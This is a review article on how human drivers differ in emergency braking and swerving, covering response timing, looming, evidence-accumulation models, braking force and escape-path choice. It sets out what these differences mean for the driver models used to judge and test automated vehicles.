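# How human drivers differ in emergencies, and what that means for modelling the safety of automated vehicles

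## What an emergency response is and why automated vehicles need models of it

An emergency response is what a driver does in the few seconds between the start of a sudden hazard and either a collision or an escape. The driver may brake, steer, do both, or do nothing. Road designers and crash investigators have long needed data on how drivers respond, especially how quickly they act. Engineers now also build computer models of these responses to assess automated vehicles, which can do the whole driving task themselves, at least under set conditions (Levels 3 to 5 on the SAE scale of driving automation). Drivers vary a great deal in how they respond, and whether a model needs to include that variation depends on what the model is for.

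In *Looking for an out*, Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) studied how drivers respond when an oncoming car drifts across the centre line. In a simulator study with the University of Leeds, participants drove for about 13 uneventful minutes before facing this conflict on a two-lane suburban road in Britain. Both cars were travelling at 40 mph (64 km/h) and were about 184 metres apart when the oncoming car began to drift. If neither had changed speed or direction, they would have met in 5.15 seconds.

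The driver has to notice the drift. Drivers sense closing speed partly through looming, the growth of an approaching object's image on the eye, but at long range the image grows too slowly to perceive. According to Green's *Driver Reaction Time*, people notice movement across their path far more easily than movement straight towards them, so the sideways drift is probably the earliest clue here.

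After noticing an oncoming car drift, the driver still has to judge whether it will stay on its own side, because oncoming cars wander a little all the time and nearly always do. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) treats this judgement as evidence accumulation, in which signs of danger add up until they reach a threshold and trigger action. The simulated driver initially assumes that other cars keep to their lanes. Each moment in which the oncoming car does otherwise adds to a running total of surprise, and when the total is high enough, the simulated driver replaces its plan.

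Now the driver needs an escape path, which is a way to avoid the collision by braking, steering or both. Choosing one is the hard part of this conflict because the driver has to do it before knowing what the other car will do. Steering towards the kerb works if the other car returns to its own side but fails if it keeps coming across, and the reverse is true of steering towards the centre of the road.

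Green estimates that the movement itself, lifting a foot off the accelerator and pressing the brake, takes only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, and that steering is 0.15 to 0.3 seconds faster than braking because the hands are already on the wheel. In an emergency, the brakes then take about 0.3 seconds to engage fully. In Green's worked example, a car at 55 mph (89 km/h) on a dry road travels 37 metres during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, 7 metres while the brakes engage and 41 metres while they stop it. The car therefore covers a little over half of the 85 metres before the brakes are fully engaged.

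Textbooks present much the same sequence. The National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024), a US toolbox for road safety practitioners, lists the stages as detection, identification, decision and response, and warns that not every situation contains all four. Real responses are even less orderly. Many drivers lift off the accelerator before they have worked out what is happening, and some steer one way and then the other as the oncoming car's path becomes clearer.

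It is also often unclear when to start timing a response. A brake light comes on at a definite instant, but a drift out of lane has no definite start, and *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) makes the same point about conflicts in real traffic generally. Response time here means the time from the start of the hazard to the first evasive braking or steering, so any figure for it depends on where a study places those two points. Johnson and colleagues started timing when the oncoming car began to leave its lane and stopped when the driver had pressed the brake pedal more than 15 per cent of the way or turned the wheel at least five degrees. They timed the release of the accelerator separately.

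### Conflicts, near-crashes and tails

A conflict is a situation in which two road users will collide unless at least one of them changes course or speed. Two measures of time describe how tight things are, and they are easy to confuse. The time gap is the time a following vehicle needs to cover the distance to the vehicle ahead. Time to collision, or TTC, is the time left before impact if neither party changes speed or direction. For one car behind another:

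time gap = distance ÷ own speed

TTC = distance ÷ (own speed − speed of the car ahead)

A car travelling at 30 metres per second, 45 metres behind another, has a time gap of 1.5 seconds. If the car ahead is also doing 30, there is no time to collision (TTC), however close the two are, because the distance is not shrinking. If the car ahead slows to 20, the TTC is 4.5 seconds. The 5.15 seconds in the oncoming-car conflict is also a TTC. Researchers compute TTC in different ways, and some studies of crossing traffic use the time until the driver's own car would reach the expected point of collision, so figures from different studies may not be directly comparable.

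A near-crash is a conflict that ended without contact because someone made an urgent manoeuvre. The best-known collection comes from SHRP2, a US study that recorded ordinary people driving instrumented cars on public roads. Hankey, Perez and McClafferty (2016), in *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, set four conditions: no contact, no premeditation, a need for evasive action, and a need for that action to be rapid. They classed events where evasion was necessary but not urgent as crash-relevant conflicts. Trained staff distinguished the two from video, but the boundary is not sharp because a near-crash has no impact to measure. Researchers accept this because near-crashes are much more common than crashes, roughly 10 to 15 times as common according to the US road safety agency NHTSA.

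The remaining terms are statistical. In an invented example, a hundred drivers meet the same hazard. Ninety brake after 1.5 seconds, and ten, who were looking elsewhere, brake after 4 seconds. The distribution is the full set of response times and how often each occurs. The 95th percentile is the shortest time within which at least 95 of the hundred brake, here 4 seconds. The ten slow drivers form the tail, the rare extreme end of the distribution. The average is 1.75 seconds, although no driver responds in exactly that time. A system that gave drivers two seconds to brake would allow more than the average time, but too little for one driver in ten.

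### What the models are for

Driver models do several jobs in road safety. Three of them matter for automated vehicles, and they ask for rather different things.

One use of these models is to set the standard for judging automated vehicles. When an automated vehicle crashes, a regulator wants to know whether a good human driver would have crashed too, and a reference driver model stands in for that human. The usual method is counterfactual simulation, in which researchers take a recorded conflict and replace the real driver's response with the model's. If the model avoids the collision, the conflict counts as preventable, and the automated vehicle should avoid it too. United Nations rules for automated lane keeping include two such models of a "competent and careful" driver. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024)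 tests both. The US robotaxi company Waymo (2026) compares its own vehicles with a model it calls ReD.

A model used as a safety standard can reasonably represent a single driver, because a standard needs one threshold. Poor systems will pass if that reference driver reacts too late, but if its reflexes are superhuman, vehicles will be blamed for crashes that no person could have prevented. The model need not resemble most drivers, but those who set the standard must be able to explain why it is fair to require that level of performance and no more.

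Developers also need models of emergency responses to control the other cars when they test automated vehicles in simulation. If the simulated drivers always brake immediately and hard, they will prevent crashes that the automated vehicle's mistakes would otherwise cause, and if they never react, too many of those mistakes will end in crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) found that simulated drivers in two existing crash-generation programs, LD-scene and Strive, showed awareness of the risk for a long time but hardly any emergency response just before impact. The paper's own program, CrashSim, came closer to the gradual build-up of real crashes, though its developers made the comparison. Simulated traffic should include late brakers, hard brakers and swervers in about the proportions in which they occur on the road.

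The last use of these models is to predict how a person will take over control. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may be watching a video when the system reaches its limits and asks for help, and the designer has to decide how many seconds of warning to give. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers, measuring takeover time from the request to the person's first deliberate steering or braking. These times typically have a long tail on the slow side, so a warning based on the mean is too short for the slowest people. A needlessly early warning also makes outcomes worse, and people may take a very early request for a false alarm. The designer therefore needs a fairly precise estimate of the tail, which small experiments are poor at providing because a study with 40 participants will include,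 on average, only two of the slowest 5 per cent.

### Where the variation comes from

Heterogeneity, or variation in responses, has three sources. Some people are habitually quicker or more cautious than others. The same person also responds differently from one occasion to the next. Finally, situations differ, and a hazard that appears suddenly gets a faster response than one that builds up slowly. Johnson and colleagues measured response times of 3.5 to 4 seconds to a gradual drift, above the rough range of 0.5 to 2.5 seconds that the National Academies give for earlier research.

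How much of a driver's behaviour seems to come from the person and how much from the moment can depend on how it is measured. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) illustrates this with ordinary car-following rather than emergencies. In the study, 63 people each made up to four short motorway drives in a simulator. When the researchers summarised each drive as a whole, stable differences between people accounted for 52 to 61 per cent of the variance in the main driving measures, and the traffic and road conditions that the experiment varied accounted for 2 to 10 per cent. But when they estimated the time gap that drivers seemed to want in each stretch of close following, only 16 per cent of the unexplained variance lay between people. Another 29 per cent lay between drives by the same person and 55 per cent between stretches within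 one drive, though part of that last share is estimation error, since some stretches lasted only 15 seconds.

An emergency is a single short episode, so the second calculation is probably the better guide. If so, a simulation that gives each driver a fixed temperament misses much of what makes responses vary. Drivers also differ in how much their own behaviour varies. *Characterizing driver heterogeneity within stochastic traffic simulation* (2021) compared drivers in the same vehicle and found that most of the mild drivers kept to a narrow range of behaviour, while some others ranged widely.

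Nobody has a comparable breakdown for the oncoming-car conflict, because the emergency surprises a driver only once. Earlier simulator studies found that drivers responded faster when the emergency was repeated, so Johnson and colleagues gave each participant only one. With one response per person, no statistical technique can separate a slow driver from an ordinary driver who happened to respond slowly that time. A car that learns its owner's habits and adjusts the takeover warning to suit them will help if the owner is usually slow to respond, but much less if the slowness is occasional.

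### Where the evidence comes from

Driving simulators let researchers put every participant in the same conflict, including conflicts that could kill on a real road. But participants know they can't be hurt, so, as Johnson and colleagues accept, the differences between conditions are more trustworthy than the absolute times and forces.

Test tracks and staged incidents on real roads add a real car with real braking forces. But experimenters can stage only fairly safe hazards, and people who know they are in a trial may expect one. *Brake Perception-Reaction Times of Older and Younger Drivers* addressed the problem of expectation by having unsuspecting people drive their own cars on ordinary roads for a long time before the incident.

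Naturalistic recordings capture real emergencies with real consequences. The SHRP2 study, for example, followed about 3,400 drivers at six US sites between 2010 and 2013. Its analysts found most near-crashes by searching the data for signs such as hard braking, which can easily miss a driver who never saw the hazard and escaped by luck.

Vehicle crash recorders and crash investigations based on site visits and interviews provide data on severe events that the other methods rarely capture. These data exclude collisions that drivers avoided, and it can be hard to establish what a driver did before a crash. For example, Johnson and colleagues compare two such studies, one of which found evasive action in 32 per cent of cases and the other in 100 per cent.

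Researchers then narrow the data further to suit their question. Olleja and colleagues worked with cut-ins, in which a car from the next lane moves in close ahead. An earlier team had extracted 685 such events from SHRP2 and reviewed 209 of them, and 38 remained after both teams' exclusions. The teams excluded some events because the video was poor, and others because the driver had steered instead of braking or because distraction had contributed to the event. Excluding steering and distraction was reasonable, since the models under test can only brake and are supposed to represent an attentive driver. But it means that the 38 events do not show the full range of how people respond to cut-ins.

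Whether a model of one typical driver is good enough depends partly on what "typical" means. It can mean the average of many responses, the most common response, or the response of a careful driver. These differ greatly in the oncoming-car conflict. If half the drivers steer towards the kerb and half towards the centre of the road, their average response is to steer straight on, into the other car. A model of a careful driver may be a sensible standard for an automated vehicle to meet, but it is useless for predicting who will be slow to take the wheel. How wrong each kind of model is depends on how much real drivers vary, beginning with their timing and braking force.

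## When drivers start to respond and how hard they brake

Road engineers have traditionally treated perception-reaction time, the time between a hazard becoming visible and the driver pressing the brake, as a fixed number. The US road design manual from AASHTO, the state highway association, allows 2.5 seconds and then assumes a moderate deceleration of 3.4 metres per second squared. At 100 km/h, a car travels 69 metres in those 2.5 seconds and another 114 metres while braking, so a road designed for that speed must give drivers a clear view of about 183 metres.

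The design figure is deliberately generous, but crash investigators want a typical figure because they have to judge whether a particular driver was slow. Green's much-cited 2000 review put typical times at about 0.7 seconds for a hazard the driver fully expects, 1.25 seconds for something unexpected but common, such as brake lights coming on ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a real surprise. If the evidence suggests that a driver took 2.5 seconds to brake for a surprise, a lawyer can argue that the driver was not paying attention.

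Measured response times vary from driver to driver and from one situation to another. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (2025) cites a study by Marco Dozza in which they ranged from 0.75 to 1.97 seconds in daylight, with a median of 1.38, and from 1.07 to 2.88 seconds at night, with a median of 1.63. The shift of the whole distribution between situations is a bigger problem for a standard figure than the spread, because a designer can allow for spread by choosing a slow value. The Finnish psychologist Heikki Summala made this objection to Green's figures at the time, citing evidence that drivers respond to highly unexpected events within a second if the danger is urgent enough.

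Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, compared four simulator experiments that show how much the average can vary. All four used the same scene, in which another vehicle overtakes the participant and then brakes for no apparent reason. They differed only in speeds, gaps, braking rates and, in one case, the type of vehicle. Deceleration is in g, where 1 g is 9.8 metres per second squared.

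| Participant's vehicle and speed | Time gap | Deceleration of vehicle ahead | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 80 km/h | 1.3 s | 0.60 g | 1.11 s |
| Truck, 80 km/h | 1.5 s | 0.35 g | 1.82 s |
| Car, 70 km/h | 1.5 s | 0.51 g | 2.17 s |
| Car, 90 km/h | 2.5 s | 0.55 g | 3.10 s |

Participants in the last experiment took three times as long to respond as those in the first, partly because they were looking at a display inside the car when the braking began. They also had a longer gap, and the danger took longer to develop, so the difference doesn't show that they were naturally three times slower.

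### Looming

Simple geometry explains why drivers cannot perceive looming at long range. The visual angle, θ, is the angle that the vehicle ahead takes up in the driver's view. For a vehicle of width W at distance D, with the gap closing at speed v, the angle and its rate of growth are roughly:

θ = W ÷ D

rate of growth of θ = W × v ÷ D²

Because the distance is squared in the second formula, the image barely grows at long range but grows quickly just before impact. In laboratory tests, people who are expecting the growth notice it at about 0.003 radians per second. For a car 1.8 metres wide and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, that happens at 77 metres, 7.7 seconds before impact. For unexpected hazards in real traffic, some researchers put the detection threshold as high as 0.02 or 0.03 radians per second. At 0.02, the same driver would not notice the growth until the car was 30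 metres away, three seconds before impact. Schumann and colleagues give their simulated driver a threshold of this kind, so part of its delay in responding to a braking car occurs because it cannot detect small closing speeds.

Dividing the angle's rate of growth by the angle itself gives v ÷ D, or 1 ÷ TTC, which researchers call inverse tau. It is a convenient measure of urgency because the driver could in principle get it from the image alone, without knowing the distance, the speed or the size of the vehicle ahead. An inverse tau of 0.2 per second corresponds to a TTC of five seconds, and 0.5 per second to a TTC of two seconds.

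### What recorded emergencies showed

Markkula and colleagues used inverse tau to analyse 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes, all rear-end. The SHRP2 study supplied 257 of the recordings. The other 100 came from the ANNEXT project, which used cameras in commercial fleets in the United States and Africa and so added trucks and buses. Annotators marked where each driver was looking and how wide the vehicle ahead appeared in the video, and the researchers calculated the looming from those widths.

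They examined the last six seconds before the impact or, in a near-crash, before the lowest TTC. If the driver had glanced away during that time, they examined only the part after the driver's eyes returned to the road. They excluded some drivers, including those who never looked back and those whose eyes had closed, leaving 323 events. The driver braked in 309 of these, with or without steering.

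The researchers fitted a line made of three straight pieces to each braking trace. In this line, deceleration stays level at first, usually near zero, then grows at a steady rate from the brake onset until it levels off at a maximum. A computer tried a grid of possible values and kept the combination that came closest to the recording. This gave three numbers for each emergency: when the braking began, how quickly it built up and how hard it became. The line accounted for at least 70 per cent of the variation in the trace in 282 of the 301 events with enough data, and the researchers analysed only those events. Some of the poor fits came from drivers who released the brake early or moved the pedal rapidly up and down.

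The events fell into two groups, depending on whether the driver was watching the road when looming passed an inverse tau of 0.2. In 142 events the driver was looking away at that point. These drivers braked an average of 0.42 seconds after looking back, and all but one braked within a second. Among them, car drivers braked sooner when the vehicle ahead was looming faster. In the other 122 events the driver was watching the road. Of these drivers, 80 braked within a second after looming passed 0.2, 20 had already braked and 22 took more than a second.

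Brake lights, the usual starting point for measuring reaction time, explained much less. In 59 per cent of the events, the lights ahead were already on when the analysed period began and stayed on throughout. In another 7 per cent, they never came on. In the remaining third, most drivers braked more than a second after the lights came on, and some braked five or six seconds after, which is probably too long to be a reaction to the lights.

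These data contain only crashes and near-crashes, so they leave out drivers who braked early and gently. This could explain why so few drivers braked before looming reached 0.2, and Markkula and colleagues accept that it probably biases their figures towards late and weak braking. But this selection does not explain why so many drivers braked just after looming reached 0.2, and it cannot affect the simulator experiments, which include everyone who took part. When the researchers used the pattern from the recordings to predict the average response times in the four simulator experiments, the predictions accounted for 73 per cent of the variation between them. A fixed reaction time would have accounted for none of it, though four averages make a small test.

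By a rough calculation, about half of the two-second difference between the quickest and slowest experiments is time in which there was not yet much danger to see. In the quickest, TTC fell to five seconds about 0.9 seconds after the vehicle ahead started braking, and participants braked 0.2 seconds later. In the slowest, TTC took 1.95 seconds to fall that far, and participants braked 1.15 seconds later. The other half of the difference, which arose after TTC reached five seconds, needs another explanation, because if drivers simply braked when looming reached a set level, the delay after that point would be the same in both experiments.

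### Evidence accumulation

Evidence accumulation supplies one. Psychologists developed these models for simple laboratory decisions, such as judging which way a field of dots is moving. In a version for braking, the driver's total evidence A changes in each instant by:

dA = k × (1 ÷ TTC) × dt + σ × dW

The driver brakes when A reaches a boundary, B. The first term is looming multiplied by k, the driver's sensitivity to it. The second is random noise of size σ, which represents fluctuations in the brain and makes the same person respond at different times to identical events. Fuller versions of the model include other evidence, such as brake lights, which count in favour of braking, or a turn signal, which counts against it because it suggests that the vehicle ahead is about to leave the lane.

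As an example with invented values, suppose there is no noise, k is 1, B is 0.3 and the gap closes at a constant speed. If the TTC is T when the driver first looks, the evidence after t seconds is the natural logarithm of T ÷ (T − t), which reaches 0.3 when t is 0.26 × T. In a slow conflict with an initial TTC of 8 seconds, the driver brakes after 2.1 seconds, with 5.9 seconds left to impact. In a fast conflict with an initial TTC of 3 seconds, the driver brakes sooner, after 0.8 seconds, but with only 2.2 seconds left.

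Under the older rule of thumb, the driver would brake after 1.5 seconds in both conflicts. With a looming threshold of 0.2, the driver would brake after three seconds in the slow conflict and instantly in the fast one, and no human can brake instantly.

The model also explains why response times vary more in slow conflicts. If cautious drivers have a boundary of 0.2 and others a boundary of 0.4, they brake after 1.5 and 2.6 seconds in the slow conflict, and after 0.5 and 1.0 seconds in the fast one. The same difference in boundaries produces a larger gap in response times when the conflict develops slowly. This matches the recordings, where drivers who looked back to find the threat already advanced took nearly the same time to respond, while the response times of those who watched it develop varied widely.

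The direct evidence for accumulation is decent but more limited than it looks. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, reviewed 28 publications that apply accumulation models to traffic. Seven compared accumulation with a fixed perceptual threshold. Five of those favoured accumulation, one found a partial improvement and one favoured the threshold. But two of the five analysed the same data, and the other three share an author with the review. In one of the five, an ordinary statistical regression fitted the same braking data better than the accumulation model did. Markkula and colleagues never fitted an accumulation model to their recordings, so the match is only qualitative, and an earlier version of the model braked too soon behind stationary vehicles. It is well established that response timing depends on how the conflict develops. The idea that drivers time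 their responses by adding up looming is a good working theory. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes both threshold and accumulation models.

### How hard drivers brake

A driver who responds quickly can still crash by pressing the brake too gently or too slowly. The car sets the upper limit on deceleration. *Estimation of driver control limitations and adaptation of intervention strategies* (Lundmark and Milevski, 2026), a master's thesis written with Volvo Cars, cites tests in which two cars with anti-lock brakes decelerated at an average of 0.90 and 0.96 g on dry asphalt and about 0.8 g on wet asphalt.

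In the recordings that Markkula and colleagues analysed, braking built up faster when looming was stronger at the moment the driver began to brake. *Kinematic Discriminants of Deceleration Behavior Modes in Car-Following* (2026) reports the same result from another experiment. Markkula and colleagues suggest that drivers press the pedal in steps, pressing further when the image of the vehicle ahead keeps growing after they expected it to stop. This would explain why braking builds up faster in worse situations.

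How quickly drivers build up braking matters nearly as much as how soon they respond. In a simulator study that Lundmark and Milevski review, drivers took between 0.92 and 4.21 seconds to go from first touching the brake to pressing it fully, and those in less urgent situations more often braked in stages. For a car at 90 km/h that eventually decelerates at 8 metres per second squared, taking two seconds instead of one to reach that deceleration adds more than 11 metres to the stopping distance. Response times measured only until the foot touches the pedal leave out this build-up.

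Maximum deceleration is harder to predict. In near-crashes it rose somewhat with urgency, but the correlation was only about 0.2 to 0.3, so urgency explains only a little of the variation. In crashes there was no significant relationship. Markkula and colleagues think that drivers in near-crashes stop pressing harder once the danger has passed, while those in crashes brake as hard as the car can or as they are willing to. Trucks and buses increased their braking more slowly and reached lower maximum deceleration.

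Drivers often brake much less hard than the car allows. Lundmark and Milevski describe a test-track study from 2010 in which 64 drivers unexpectedly met an obstacle across the full width of the road. Only 11 managed to stop. Those 11 averaged 0.48 g, and the hardest-braking driver reached 0.61 g. Drivers in the study pressed the pedal with 36 pounds of force on average, about 18 per cent of the 196 pounds they could have managed. The deceleration figures are better evidence of weak braking than the pedal forces, because full braking can take far less than a driver's full leg strength. *The effect of an occlusion-induced delay on braking behavior in critical situations* (de Winter, Saffarian and Senders, 2022) used a driving simulator in which about 34 pounds already counted as full braking.

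Many drivers do not brake fully at first, probably because they lack practice. Markkula (2015) argues in *Driver behavior models for evaluating automotive active safety* that people control a car with habits that work very well in routine driving but can fail in situations they almost never meet. In the United States, police record one injury crash for every 3 million kilometres driven. Drivers are used to stopping for traffic lights but have seldom or never made a full emergency stop. De Winter and colleagues cite an earlier study in which many drivers quickly pressed the pedal as far as they normally would, about a third of its travel, and pushed further only after they had thought about the situation.

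Car makers built brake assist to deal with this. In simulator trials in the early 1990s, engineers at Daimler-Benz saw that most drivers in an emergency hit the pedal quickly but not hard enough. They designed a system that detects an emergency from the speed of the pedal and applies full braking for as long as the driver keeps pressing. Mercedes-Benz introduced it in 1996, and the European Union later required brake assist on new cars. The system works well for these drivers but does little for those who press slowly or late. It can also make a needless emergency stop when a startled driver hits the pedal quickly.

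De Winter and colleagues saw both of those other problems in a small experiment. They had 12 people follow a car at 96 km/h and briefly blanked the screens when it began to brake, to delay their response. When the car ahead braked gently, participants made up for a two-second delay by braking harder, and some pressed the pedal fully when they didn't need to. When it braked hard and the gap was only half a second, braking harder could not make up for the delay. Without brake lights, participants collided in 30 per cent of these trials, and a 0.4-second blank raised that to 67 per cent. They knew that the car ahead would keep braking, so surprised drivers would presumably do worse.

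Recent crash recordings also suggest that drivers often lack time more than braking force. Lundmark and Milevski analysed 9,829 crashes that Volvo cars had recorded automatically. Among drivers who braked, 58.9 per cent reached the maximum deceleration that can be requested from the brakes. In about half of the cases, though, the last braking began less than a second before the impact. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs about two seconds of full braking to stop, so many of these drivers braked as hard as the car allowed and still had no chance of stopping.

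The recorded signal includes amplification by the braking system, so the 58.9 per cent does not show that most drivers now press hard enough. Some may have pressed quickly and had the system add the rest. Maximum requests were also more common when assistance systems such as automatic emergency braking had been active. The thesis is not entirely consistent about the share. A separate count has 71 per cent of all cases reaching the maximum exactly once, which is impossible if a quarter of the cars did not brake at all and only 58.9 per cent of the rest ever reached it. On snow and ice, drivers requested about as much deceleration as on dry roads but got much less, so a model that turns pedal input directly into deceleration would overestimate drivers' braking in winter.

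### The spread that remains

Much of the apparent variation between drivers therefore comes from differences in the situations they were in. A simulation that draws every driver's response time from one fixed distribution will include too many slow responses in urgent conflicts and too many fast ones in conflicts that develop slowly.

But a good deal of variation remains after allowing for the situation. Markkula and colleagues timed braking from the moment looming reached 0.2 in the 90 events in which brake lights came on while the driver was watching, and found a standard deviation of 0.77 seconds. At 100 km/h, a driver who is one standard deviation slower than average travels another 21 metres before braking. Some of this variation is measurement error, because some of the recordings updated the vehicle's speed only once a second.

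The researchers further reduced the influence of the situation by expressing brake onset as a share of the time available, where 0 means braking just as looming reaches 0.2 and 1 means braking at the moment of impact. This removed most of the dependence on urgency from the recordings, leaving one distribution for drivers who were watching the road and another for those who looked back late. The simulator experiments are less consistent on this scale. By the same rough calculation as before, participants used about a tenth of the available time on average in the quickest experiment and about four tenths in the slowest.

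The fitted curve is least certain for the drivers who respond latest. It predicts that 2.4 per cent of car drivers who looked back late will fail to brake before impact, but in the recordings 6 out of 115 failed, or 5.2 per cent. Markkula and colleagues suggest the gap may not be a fault in the curve, because they applied looser selection rules to events without braking and annotators may have missed some very late braking. With only six cases, the true share could be between about 2 and 11 per cent. The curve describes the great majority of drivers well, but a safety analysis that counts crashes would give very different results at 2 per cent than at 11 per cent.

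The recordings also don't show whether the drivers who responded latest are habitually slow, because they rarely capture the same driver twice. Some drivers responded late because of what they expected. In the videos of the latest responses, the vehicle ahead had often done something misleading, such as signalling to leave the motorway and then stopping in its lane. Modelling studies have not settled the question either. Of the 28 publications that Bontje and colleagues reviewed, 14 fitted a single set of values to all participants together, and only one of those also estimated how the values differ from person to person. A model with one set of values for everyone can reproduce the spread of the whole group without describing any driver in it.

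## The choice between braking and swerving

Two drivers who respond to a hazard at the same moment can still go in opposite directions, because drivers can steer as well as brake. Johnson and colleagues designed their oncoming-car experiment to study this choice. Their results suggest that drivers look for an escape path and usually take it when they can tell where it is.

### Three paths for one oncoming car

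Johnson and colleagues divided 64 drivers, aged 22 to 82, into three groups. Every participant met the same oncoming car 5.15 seconds away, and only its path differed between the groups. On the steep path, the car crossed the participant's lane almost to the kerb, which left room to pass on the side nearer the centre of the road. On the shallow path, only about half the car's width came over the centre line, which left room on the kerb side. On the medium path, the car moved into the middle of the lane and headed straight for the participant, who could not tell whether it would keep going or turn back.

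| Path of oncoming car | Drivers | Avoided collision | Side on which they passed | Braked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 21 | 19 | Centre of the road | About 60% |
| Medium | 22 | 3 | Centre of the road | About 60% |
| Shallow | 21 | 20 | Kerb | About 20% |

On the shallow path, most drivers steered a little towards the kerb without braking and then straightened up. Three hardly steered because they were already driving close to the kerb. On the steep path, drivers most often braked and then steered towards the centre. Several needed only a small turn of the wheel at the end, since braking had given the other car time to get across. Others steered without braking, and the two who crashed steered too late.

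Drivers on the medium path followed no typical sequence, and were about equally likely to begin by braking, steering towards the kerb or steering towards the centre. About half steered towards the kerb at some point and about 85 per cent towards the centre, so at least a third did both. Many steered towards the kerb first, as if they expected the other car to return to its own side, then steered towards the centre when it kept coming. The three who avoided the other car all steered towards the centre and did not brake. Two of them then ran over the edge of the road while correcting their course, so only one of the 22 drivers both avoided the car and stayed on the road.

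Time pressure cannot explain these differences, because the time available was the same in all three groups. The medium path still allowed a driver to get past by steering towards the centre without braking, but drivers could only know that afterwards. Schumann and colleagues' simulated driver reproduces the main pattern.

The difference between 19 escapes out of 21 and 3 out of 22 is too large to be chance. On the medium path, though, the true share of drivers who would escape could be anywhere from about 3 to 35 per cent. A sample of 22 people is too small to estimate the proportions of drivers who steer towards the kerb, steer towards the centre or brake in an ambiguous conflict, for simulations that need them.

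The groups did not differ in how soon they first reacted, which nearly always meant lifting off the accelerator. Lechner and Malaterre found the same in an earlier experiment and thought this first movement was a reflex. Drivers on the shallow path then braked or steered soonest and those on the steep path latest, and most of that gap came from steering.

### Working out which escape paths exist

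To judge whether a driver had an escape path, researchers need a definition that does not depend on how the event ended. Johnson and colleagues used reachable sets, which engineers developed to check whether an automated vehicle's planned path is safe. A reachable set contains every combination of position, speed and heading that a vehicle could have at a given future moment. The calculation has five steps.

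1. Pick a moment during the conflict and record the state of both cars.
2. Set limits on what each car can do. The participant's car may brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, speed up at 5 and accelerate sideways at 6 in either direction. The oncoming car has the same limits for braking and speeding up, but it may accelerate sideways only towards its own lane, at up to 4.
3. Move forward by a short time step. Apply every permitted control to every state in the current set, which gives the next set.
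4. Do this for the oncoming car first and then for the participant's car. Delete every state of the participant's car that overlaps somewhere the oncoming car could be.
5. Repeat until the calculation reaches four seconds ahead.

In symbols, step 3 is:

R(τ + Δτ) = { s + Δτ × f(s, u) }, for every state s in R(τ) and every permitted control u

R(τ) is the set of states that the car could be in after τ seconds, Δτ is the time step, and f gives the rate at which the state changes under a control u, such as full braking with the wheel turned left. Johnson and colleagues call what is left after the deletions the drivable area. If any of it remains at the end, the driver has an escape path that works whatever the other car does within its limits. If none remains, the driver may still avoid a collision, but no course guarantees it. Until the oncoming car begins to leave its lane, the calculation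 assumes that it will stay there.

Sometimes an escape path becomes safe only shortly before a collision. Suppose an oncoming car is moving sideways across the driver's lane at 2 metres per second, and can accelerate back towards its own side at 4 metres per second squared. Two seconds before the cars meet, it could still end up 4 metres back towards its own lane, so the space behind it is not safe. If it keeps moving the same way, then one second before they meet it only has time to return to where it is at that moment, so the space behind it has become safe.

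On the steep path, an escape path opened towards the centre once the oncoming car could no longer return to its lane. On the shallow path, an escape path opened towards the kerb when the car straightened out, about 1 to 1.5 seconds earlier than on the other two. That order roughly matches the order in which drivers responded. For the medium-path driver Johnson and colleagues use as an example, the drivable area disappeared when the car crossed the line and did not reappear.

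The match depends heavily on the assumption in step 2 that the oncoming car will not swerve any further towards the kerb. This assumption is why the shallow path opens early, and without it the escape path usually appears much later. Johnson and colleagues argue that drivers could plausibly believe this, since people tend to expect things to carry on as they are and other drivers to return to their own side. But they chose the limits themselves and did not measure what their participants believed, so the calculation offers a possible explanation for the response times but does not test it.

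### Less time: more swerving or more braking?

Most earlier experiments used a crossing conflict, in which a car pulls out from a side road. Lechner and Malaterre ran the best-known one, published in 1991, in the Daimler-Benz driving simulator. McGehee, Mazzae and colleagues (2000) describe it in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake Systems Research Program Task 5, Part 1*. Forty-nine people drove at 90 to 100 km/h for about ten minutes, believing this was only practice, and then came to a junction where they had right of way. A car waiting on the right pulled out when they were 2.0, 2.4 or 2.8 seconds away, then braked and stopped across their lane.

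Only ten of the 49 drivers avoided the crossing car, six by braking, three by swerving and one by doing both. Drivers with more time were more likely just to brake, while those with less were more likely to swerve in front of the car, usually without braking. Those who steered behind it tended to have more time and to brake first. McGehee and colleagues think these drivers were steering for the larger gap. Braking gives the crossing car time to move on, which widens the gap behind it, while a driver who hopes to get past in front has to keep going.

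Later experiments found much the same pattern. Weber and colleagues (2015) had people drive a real car in a closed area while a headset showed them virtual traffic. Drivers braked or steered behind the crossing car when they had around four seconds, and steered in front of it when they had less than two. Hu and Li (2017) found the same for cars coming from the right, but 60 per cent of drivers steered behind cars from the left, against 35 per cent for cars from the right. Johnson and colleagues suspect this was because the car from the left first came into view further to the side. When Li, Rakotonirainy and Yan (2019) staged a crossing conflict with five seconds to go, every driver only braked.

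In rear-end conflicts, most drivers seem to brake without swerving, even when they have room to steer. Sarkar, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Steering or braking avoidance response in SHRP2 rear-end crashes and near-crashes*, reviewed 286 recordings from the US naturalistic study, all but eight of them near-crashes. In 255 the driver only braked, and in 31 the driver braked and then steered into another lane. The reviewers judged from the video that 180 of the drivers had room to steer, so at least 149 of those drivers stayed in their lane.

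To find out what separated the two groups, Sarkar and colleagues trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which sorts events by a series of yes-or-no questions. The TTC when the driver visibly reacted was the most useful piece of information, and whether there was somewhere to steer came third. In their example tree, drivers who had been watching the road and had a free lane changed lanes if they reacted with more than 4.1 seconds left, and only braked if they had less. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that drivers who notice the danger late do not have time to change lanes.

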